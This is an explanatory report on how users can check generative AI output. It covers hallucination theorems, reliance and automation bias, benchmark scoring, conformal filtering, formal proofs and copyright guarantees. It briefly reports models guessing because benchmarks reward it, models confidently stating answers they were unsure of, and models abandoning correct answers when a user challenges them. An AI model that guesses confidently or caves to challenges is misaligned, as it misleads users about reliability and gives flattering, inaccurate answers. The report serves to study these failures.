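# Checking the output of generative AI: how well users can do it, and who bears the burden

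## What does it mean to check an AI system's output?

In this report, checking an AI system's output means comparing it with outside evidence before relying on it. Generative AI is software that produces new text, code, images or other content on request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to draft letters, write programs, summarise documents, and ask about their health or legal rights. Each chatbot runs on a generative model, a system that has learned from a very large body of data how likely pieces of content are to follow one another, and that samples its output from those probabilities. The output is often right, but sometimes it is wrong in ways that a reader cannot see from the text. The companies that supply these systems generally do not guarantee the output, and they tell people to check it.

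Suppose a tenant in England who rents a flat from a private landlord wants to move out, and asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give. It replies "at least four weeks" and cites section 5 of the Protection from Eviction Act 1977. The Act is real, section 5 does deal with notices to quit, and in 2021 its text required "not less than 4 weeks". But the law changed on 1 May 2026. According to *Occupier's notice to end a periodic tenancy or licence*, by the housing charity Shelter, a tenant with a private assured periodic tenancy (now the ordinary form of private renting) must give at least two months' notice unless she and the landlord agree on less. If she gives four weeks without that agreement, the landlord can treat the notice as ineffective, and she continues to owe rent.

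### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the question and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

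$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the "temperature", is a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Say that after the words "You must give at least" only two tokens are serious candidates, "four" with a score of 2 and "two" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "four" comes up 73% of the time and "two" 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12. Whichever token wins, the rest of the sentence follows from it: "weeks" after "four", "months" after "two". Many chatbots also search for documents and add what they find to the question, which helps, but the wording of the answer still comes out of the same draw.

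At a temperature of zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token each time, so the same prompt usually gets the same answer, but not always. Services process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. Because computers round at every step, a different order can shift the scores slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that shift determines which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which the open model Qwen3-8B ran one fixed prompt at temperature zero in five batch settings. Four settings gave the same text, and the fifth gave a text that differed from the 58th token on. Suppliers also replace models behind an unchanged product name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, so an answer can change from one month to the next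 for reasons no user could detect.

How much the answers vary depends on the model and the question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 American appeal cases on which the judges had split and asked three models 20 times, at temperature zero, which side should win. The steadiest model changed its verdict at least once on 10.6% of the cases and the least steady on 50.4%. The cases were chosen to be hard, and the models date from 2024. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that answers about clinical decisions were much more stable. For 11 of 12 models, the median case produced no variation over ten repetitions, even at a temperature of 1. Newer models still contradict themselves on ordinary questions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes two runs of Claude 4.7 on whether HTTPS,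 the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, makes a website safe. One answer listed two guarantees and the other said there is only one, yet both scored 9 or more for quality.

Getting the same answer every time is some evidence that it is right, but a model can also repeat a wrong answer. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) put each of its legal questions to a model ten times and found that the most common answer was less likely to be wrong the more often it recurred. But in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 picked the same wrong option for all five phrasings of 77 out of 200 medical exam questions. Lowering a model's temperature doesn't reliably help either. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that setting it to zero can raise the rate of made-up answers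 for most models. The incorrect four-week answer is likely to recur because four weeks was the rule for years and many old web pages still give it.

Fluency is an even worse guide. The probabilities describe how text of this sort usually runs, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, and "four weeks" reads as well as "two months". *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu), a review of about 50 papers, reports that people tend to take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. That habit has some basis with a human adviser, because a person who can cite the right section without hesitation has probably read it.

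### What exactly is the checker asking?

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support, though researchers have not settled on one definition. The pure invention that the word suggests, such as a court case that never took place, is a small part of the problem, at least in everyday law. Curran and colleagues took 100 problems that people had posted on Reddit, set each in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and had three leading models of late 2024 cite and summarise a relevant law. Qualified lawyers then looked up the laws. Only 0.5% of the 900 responses cited a law that did not exist, but 54% contained some error, counting slips as small as a wrong sub-section, and 36% contained a major one. Housing was the worst subject. The models cited the New South Wales tenancy statute 32 times and never got it fully right.

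A tenant who only confirms that the Act exists has checked very little. She could also check whether the claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the output is fit and lawful for her intended use. These checks can give different results. The four-week reply is false for her, although the 2021 text of section 5 supports it. If the chatbot had answered "two months" and linked to that same old text, the claim would have been true but the source would have contradicted it.

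Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of a person who has lost a federal case in the United States against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A real rule gives 30 days for civil appeals, but its next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. In their terms, a legal claim has warrant only if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the facts, is current, and carries the legal force that the answer attributes to it. Checking that a citation is real establishes only the first of these five conditions.

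Fitness for use is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an answer can be true and well sourced but still wrong for the person who receives it. The British government's *Renters’ Rights Act overview for tenants* gives two months as the notice period and states that different rules apply to lodgers, students in halls and people who rent from a council or housing association. An accurate account of the two-month rule is therefore the wrong answer for a lodger, and a better system would have asked about the tenancy first. Output can also be true but unlawful. A landlord might have a chatbot write an advertisement that invites offers above the stated rent. Every statement in it could be true, but since 1 May 2026 a landlord in England may not encourage such offers.

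These distinctions affect a system's score. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 questions about renting in New South Wales. Its answers were correct 82.3% of the time. Two legal experts also judged whether the evidence supported each claim, whether the system should have answered at all, and whether the response contained any serious failure. Only 58.7% of the responses met every criterion that applied. In a later comparison, two versions of the system were both 83.7% accurate, but the version that compared its statements with the cited evidence passed 78% of the time, while the other passed 72%. The model is far from the best available, so its scores are weak evidence about current products. The gap between accuracy and the pass rate is more useful, because anyone who checked only the answers would have missed it.

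### Relying on an answer, rightly or wrongly

The purpose of checking is to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one, as when the tenant dismisses the correct answer, "two months", because a friend moved out on four weeks' notice the year before.

| | Tenant accepts the answer | Tenant rejects the answer |
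|---|---|---|
| Right answer ("two months") | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong answer ("four weeks") | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

All of these terms describe behavior. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still act on a wrong answer because she is short of time. For that reason, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. They add that overreliance is typically unintentional.

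The table also judges reliance by its outcome, which can seem unfair. Passi and colleagues quote a thought experiment by the researchers Fok and Weld: a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the rare case when it is wrong, this counts as overreliance. Yet a tenant who accepts "two months" without looking anything up counts as relying appropriately, because the answer happens to be right. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person. That seems the fairer test of a person's judgment, but it is harder to apply because it requires knowing how reliable the system is on this kind of question, and the tenant has no way of knowing that.

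### Automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka examined how flight crews used automated aids that monitor the aircraft's systems and alert pilots when something needs attention. The pilots were also supposed to consult their ordinary instruments. Mosier and Skitka used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself.

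The bias produces two kinds of error. A pilot commits an error of commission when he follows wrong advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine because the aid reports a fire, even though the other gauges read normal. He commits an error of omission when he misses a real fault because the aid raised no alert. In their 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced the bias largely to where people direct their attention, and reported that it affects experts as well as novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites experiments that found both errors in people reading scans. Their accuracy fell when the AI made a wrong suggestion and also when it missed a cancer, though the studies were small or artificial.

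Research on chatbots has mostly studied errors of commission, where people accept false statements, but errors of omission deserve as much attention. Suppose the tenant gets the correct answer, two months, and confirms it against the statute. Her notice must also end on the first or last day of a rental period, and if the chatbot left that out, checking the sentences on the screen won't reveal it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested the effect of such an omission by removing a key step from AI-written plans for events such as a camping trip. Participants who used the plans wrote more detailed answers but missed key information, although the screen had displayed a warning that such systems make mistakes.

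### What is different about generative output

A cockpit alert or a flag on a scan is one of a few possible outputs, and the user either accepts or overrides it. A chatbot's reply is open-ended. It may contain six claims of which five are right, so the reader has to check each claim rather than accept or reject the whole reply. Some questions also have no settled right answer. A tenant can check a notice period against the statute, but has no comparable source for checking advice on whether to move out. Chatbots can also produce pages of text in seconds, and the time needed to check them has not fallen to match.

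A chatbot's explanation comes from the same process as the claim it explains, so it isn't independent evidence for that claim. A pilot who doubts a fire alert, by contrast, can look at the engine's other gauges, which don't depend on the alert. A citation also provides no independent evidence until someone opens the source, but it is still useful because it tells the reader where to look. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" doesn't check the answer either, because the same process produces the reply. Passi and colleagues note that language models often apologise and abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. In their example, a model ends up placing the Taj Mahal in Australia.

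### Who could do the checking

A decision based on a model's output involves at least three parties. The developer is the company that builds the model or supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a letting agency with a chatbot on its website. The user is the individual who receives the output and may act on it. When the tenant uses a general chatbot directly, one company is both developer and deployer.

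The developer, the letting agency and the tenant can check different things. A developer can run a model through thousands of test questions before release, but cannot know who will ask what. The letting agency knows that its visitors will ask about notice periods. It could have replaced the old text of section 5 in the chatbot's source collection on 1 May 2026, and it could add an automatic comparison with evidence like the one Liang and colleagues tested. Only the tenant knows whether her landlord is private and whether the two of them agreed on a shorter period, but she is the least likely of the three to know that those facts matter. In the studies of legal answers by Curran and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, qualified lawyers and legal experts did the checking.

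## Can a generative model guarantee that its output is true?

No company can yet guarantee that its chatbot's free-form answers to any question will be true. Such a guarantee would leave users little to check. Narrower guarantees do exist, and nobody has proved that every model must state falsehoods, since a model that replies "I don't know" to every question never does. The theorems often cited as proof that chatbots will always make things up cover only particular kinds of model and fact.

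### Facts that appear only once

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model until it is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection of documents. The result is called a base model. During post-training, they adjust it further so that it answers questions usefully and makes fewer false claims. The best-known theorems are about base models.

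In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) studied an idealised base model. In their setting, the training documents contain no errors, each document holds at most one fact, the world never changes, and the model generates text without a prompt. They looked at arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a woman had for lunch last Tuesday and where.

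The proof starts by estimating how much the data leave out. It uses Alan Turing's finding that the chance of the next fact being new is close to the share of facts in the sample that appear only once. If 200 of the 1,000 facts in a sample appear only once, about 20% of the facts in further text will be new.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Since 20% of real text carries facts missing from the sample, about 20% of a calibrated model's output must be statements outside the sample. Among such statements, false ones far outnumber true ones, because one can make up thousands of lunches for every lunch that took place. Nothing in the data separates the true statements from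 the false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

In full, the simplest version of the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of one-off facts and $n$ is the number of training documents. It holds for at least 99% of the training sets one might draw, provided that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. For a large model the last two terms are tiny.

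The bound does not apply to facts that occur many times in the training data. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly, so Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent them, although models of the time notoriously did. The two suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The bound also does not cover the tenant's wrong answer, because the notice rule appears more than once and the theorem assumes that the law never changes. Real models err for reasons the theorem leaves out, so it sets a minimum for only one kind of error.

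### Why producing a true statement is harder than recognising one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a more general result by comparing two tasks. One is to generate a valid text. The other is to look at a text and judge whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge: accept a text if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and reject it otherwise. If that judge makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors. The bound is

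$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

and its symbols have these meanings:

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text drawn from the model is an error.
- $V$ is the set of plausible texts that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible texts that are errors, so $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts for each error. It is usually small.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the judge's misclassification rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from $E$. The judge accepts whatever the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$.
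- $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that cut-off. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts with a probability above $1/|E|$ and how often the training distribution does.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the judge can fail. First, it may accept an error. The model gives such a text a probability above $1/|E|$, but the text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test. Second, the judge may reject a valid text. A calibrated model produces low-probability texts about as often as the training distribution does. Valid texts can make up only a small part of that output, with a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, because there are $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the low-probability output consists of errors.

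As an example of the formula, suppose the training data contain nothing about a woman's date of birth, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

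Kalai and colleagues derive a version of the earlier result that covers many people at once and allows for questions and for "I don't know" as a valid reply. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts three terms from that share: $\delta$, 2/364 and a sampling term, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, the minimum is about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million, so the 20% figure is a good approximation only for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate comes close to the minimum, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

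Some errors have other causes and disappear when the model improves. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

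### Would more data help?

Under Kalai and Vempala's weaker assumptions, their lower bound on hallucination subtracts a term that grows with the size of the training collection. Beyond a certain size the bound falls below zero, so it doesn't rule out that a large enough collection could eliminate hallucination.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed within the same framework that more data alone cannot eliminate the errors of a model that still produces statements outside its training data. They call the probability that a model gives to such statements "innovation". If the training data are all true, a model can hallucinate only by innovating. They proved that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, and that its minimum error rate depends on how much it innovates, whatever the size of the training data. Adding documents may reduce innovation. Giving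 up calibration doesn't help unless the model also stops innovating.

As Das and Srivastava point out, the framework defines truth in a peculiar way. A fact is any statement that the source of the documents could have produced. For a model trained on Wikipedia, anything not in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for facts such as people's lunches and birthdays, where the data gives no information about the missing cases, but it poorly describes anything that can be derived. In October and November 2026, for example, AI systems produced correct proofs of mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, and those proofs were not in any training data.

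None of these theorems shows that a chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading theirs that way, and Kalai and colleagues head one passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because real text contains much more than stored answers, sums and refusals. Post-training moves a model some way in that direction. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which both papers reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated and that the model was less so after post-training.

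The title of Karpowicz (2025), *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, is stronger than the paper's results, which are conditional. In the main theorem, a model's components compete over a fact that they all hold, and no way of combining them can at once report that knowledge truthfully, add no unearned confidence, keep every relevant component involved and give the best available answer. Karpowicz derives an excess of confidence, and he states explicitly that the over-confident answer may be true.

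### The price of "I don't know"

A developer could make a chatbot perfectly truthful by having it decline every question, but nobody would use it. The practical problem is coverage, or how many questions a model can answer while its errors stay below some limit.

Whether a model can guarantee that its output is true depends on how well it can separate the questions it will get right from the rest, and the separation is better inside the model than in its replies. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's scores for the likeliest token to begin an answer and the likeliest token to begin a refusal. The gap between the scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, at 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is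 chance and 1 is perfect, but the answer token still scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the relevant internal components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often and cut needless refusals by a factor of 2.5. The same approach worked on models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. Some of the errors in models of this size can therefore be avoided without teaching the models anything new.

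Indiscriminate caution can stop a model from answering legitimate questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested mostly small open models with questions about concepts that do not exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what such a concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Llama 3.1 8B made things up far less often than Gemma 3 (7.3% against 73.3%). However, the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

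### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing can only help a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to guessing on a multiple-choice exam instead of leaving an answer blank. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Since developers select models partly by these scores, they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

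The traditional remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer cost $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 1, it pays to answer when the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. The right penalty depends on the user's situation. A wrong notice period could cost the tenant a month's extra rent, while "I don't know" would cost her a few minutes on Shelter's website, so she would want a high threshold. Someone doing a pub quiz would want none.

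In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scoring rule matters. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, then repeated the test with a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree.

| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with it | Score with a penalty of 1, without safeguard | Score with it |
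|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy score but raised its score when errors were penalized, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved all four models at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero, where they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, the models were so overconfident that all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a program that refused every question. Kalai and colleagues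 concede a practical weakness in the proposal, which is that people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be.

### How often current models are wrong

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark that does penalise errors. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, and the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In October 2026, their firm, Artificial Analysis, removed questions that had become too easy.

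Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not.

Gemini 4 Carbon gives few wrong answers but leaves many questions without a full answer. Artificial Analysis defines a "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini's rate is 4%, the lowest of any model, so its wrong answers amount to at most 4% of the whole test. But no model other than Fable 5.2 has a net score above 64, so Gemini can't have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right and must have left at least about a third without a full answer. A model can achieve a low hallucination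 rate by answering few questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with the third-lowest rate (8%), presumably declines most of what it is asked.

Models have improved quickly on both counts. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and had a net score of 43, so it got about 24% wrong. The questions have changed since, so the comparison is rough. Newer versions don't always score higher, however. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. The company also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

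Figures from different tests are not interchangeable, and even one test can produce several. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first put the model's hallucination rate at 4.2%. A few hours later the same page gave 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), which compared archived copies. The same edit lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. All these numbers are averages over questions that someone else chose, so a user can't tell from them how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

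### Questions that no program can settle

Another group of theorems, from the theory of computation, applies to every computer program, whatever its design or training. Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. A system that must answer yes or no to all such questions will therefore get some wrong.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks what changes if the system may abstain. In a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a refutation, and some have neither. A program could search through all possible proofs, saying yes when it finds a proof and no when it finds a refutation. It would never be wrong, but it would run forever on a statement with neither. To always reply, it needs a rule for when to stop and say "I don't know". Imamura applies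 a known result of logic to show that every computable rule of this kind will sometimes give up on a statement that does have a proof or a refutation.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot errs. It also doesn't apply where a complete procedure exists, as it does for arithmetic with addition alone. Karpowicz cites two earlier papers that seem to disagree. Xu and colleagues concluded that language models will inevitably hallucinate because they cannot learn all computable functions, while Suzuki and colleagues showed that enough good data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. Both can be true, since a model may fail on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. These limits don't affect the tenant's question, which anyone with the current statute and the facts of her tenancy can answer.

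### Guaranteeing support instead of truth

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a step engineers call retrieval. The question then becomes whether the documents support the answer, which is easier to settle than whether the answer is true. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why answers must fail to match their sources, because a system that can compare the two can also filter out mismatches. Karpowicz goes further and proves conditions under which a program can certify that an answer stays within what the given evidence entails. He adds that a supported answer can still be false, as the tenant's "four weeks" was.

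Retrieval reduces errors, though early products fell well short of their advertising. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, companies that had promoted such tools as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 on its own. Those figures are now dated, but two causes of error that Kalai and colleagues identify remain. When a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a model for guessing, and a search doesn't correct a miscalculation.

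### A guarantee that holds on average

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method called conformal factuality. It removes doubtful claims from a model's answer until everything that remains is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose the letting agency wants that guarantee for its chatbot. It collects 99 questions from its visitors, has the model answer them, and splits each answer into separate claims. A program gives each claim a confidence score, for instance by counting how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question several times. People then mark each claim as true or false. For each answer, the agency notes the lowest cut-off that would have removed all the false claims, and it sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest. The live chatbot uses the 90th as its cut-off and deletes every claim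 that scores at or below it.

The next visitor's answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, although nobody knows it. If her question comes from the same pool as the other 99, that cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 90, and so no higher than the one the agency chose, is 90%. In general, with $n$ marked answers and a tolerated failure rate of $\alpha$, the agency takes the cut-off at place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and then

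$$P(\text{all remaining claims are correct}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The argument holds even if the model is poor and the confidence scores are inaccurate. With poor scores, more claims have to be removed, and an answer with no claims left counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto reached guarantees of 80% to 90% on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems while keeping most of the original output.

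The guarantee requires new questions to resemble the old ones (technically, to be exchangeable with them). If the agency marked its 99 answers in April 2026, it marked "four weeks" as true, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds from 1 May. Even with fresh data, the guarantee is an average over all visitors. If four-fifths of them are ordinary private tenants, whose answers are fully correct 97.5% of the time, and the rest are lodgers, whose answers are fully correct only 60% of the time, the average is still exactly 90%. With more marked answers, researchers can calibrate separately for groups they know about, but not for each individual question.

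Deleting claims also doesn't fix omissions, and it can create them. If the filter keeps "you must give two months' notice" but drops "unless your landlord agrees to less", the remaining text may pass as correct while the tenant pays rent for weeks she could have avoided.

### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest guarantees are in mathematics and software. In the proof checker Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks every step against the rules of logic. The check is the same however the proof was produced, so Lean will reject any false proof that a model hallucinates.

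This became important in 2026, when AI systems began to produce mathematics faster than people could read it. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal mathematics, about 45% came with code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, the kind of mistake a checker catches when it breaks a proof.

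Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches what its author meant. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, each with a version for Lean. The conjecture is roughly that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes a certain quantity, the permanent, for large tables of numbers. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof but still has to check the definitions of "permanent" and of what counts as short, because a mistake there would leave a valid proof of some other theorem. Reading a page or so of definitions is far less work than refereeing a proof, but it takes someone who knows the field.

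In software, the gap between what is stated and what is intended is wider, because few programs come with a precise account of what they should do. A programmer might ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, but forget to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then pass.

The software proofs that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced on 22 October 2026 come with explicit limits of this kind. Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and in some cases it first had to patch bugs it had found. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so long to write. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the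 library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The guarantee is complete within those terms, but it doesn't cover longer inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or whether the library computes the right results.

A developer could do something similar for the tenant by writing the notice rules as a small program and proving that it applies them correctly to every type of tenancy and every date. The proof would still hold if the program used outdated rules, such as those from 2021.

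## Can a generative model guarantee that its output is lawful?

A general guarantee of lawful output is even harder to achieve than a guarantee of truth, because whether a text or image is lawful often depends on what someone later does with it. The text of the landlord's unlawful advertisement, which invited offers above the stated rent, would be harmless in a novel.

Whether a work is lawful can depend on how it is used. Andy Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince are an example. Warhol worked from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who had authorised a single illustration. He made 16 works from it (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023, *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*). In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against Warhol's foundation over its licensing of one portrait to a magazine, but expressly left open whether making, displaying or selling the pictures was lawful.

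Suppose an image generator produces a picture very close to a photographer's portrait. An American lecturer who projects it in a class about copying has a good claim to fair use, the exception that allows some uses of protected work without permission. A magazine that puts the same picture on its cover probably infringes copyright, unless it has bought a licence from the photographer. The generator has no information about the class, the cover or the licence. To decide whether a use is fair, American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. Nobody can determine the purpose or the market effect from the picture alone.

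### Near access-freeness

Researchers have nevertheless tried to prove guarantees about copyright. Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the facts or ideas expressed. A copyright owner who sues in the United States must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned those two requirements into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. For each protected work $C$ in the training data, they take a "safe" model that was trained without it. In the stricter of their two main versions, a model $p$ is near access-free with parameter $k$ if, for every prompt $x$, every output $y$ and every such $C$,

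$$p(y\mid x) \;\le\; 2^{k}\cdot \text{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

Adding up the inequality over many outputs gives the same bound for all the texts that are substantially similar to $C$.

If a model that never saw a 40-token verse would get each successive token right one time in eight, its chance of producing the whole verse is $2^{-120}$. With $k = 20$, the protected model's chance is at most $2^{-100}$, which is less than one in $10^{30}$. With $k = 120$, the bound is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

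Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every possible reply, the combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Say that one prompt has only three possible replies:

| Reply | Model 1 (trained on the verse) | Model 2 (never saw it) | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
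|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verse | 50% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| New text A | 30% | 50% | 30% | 59.99% |
| New text B | 20% | 49.99% | 20% | 39.99% |

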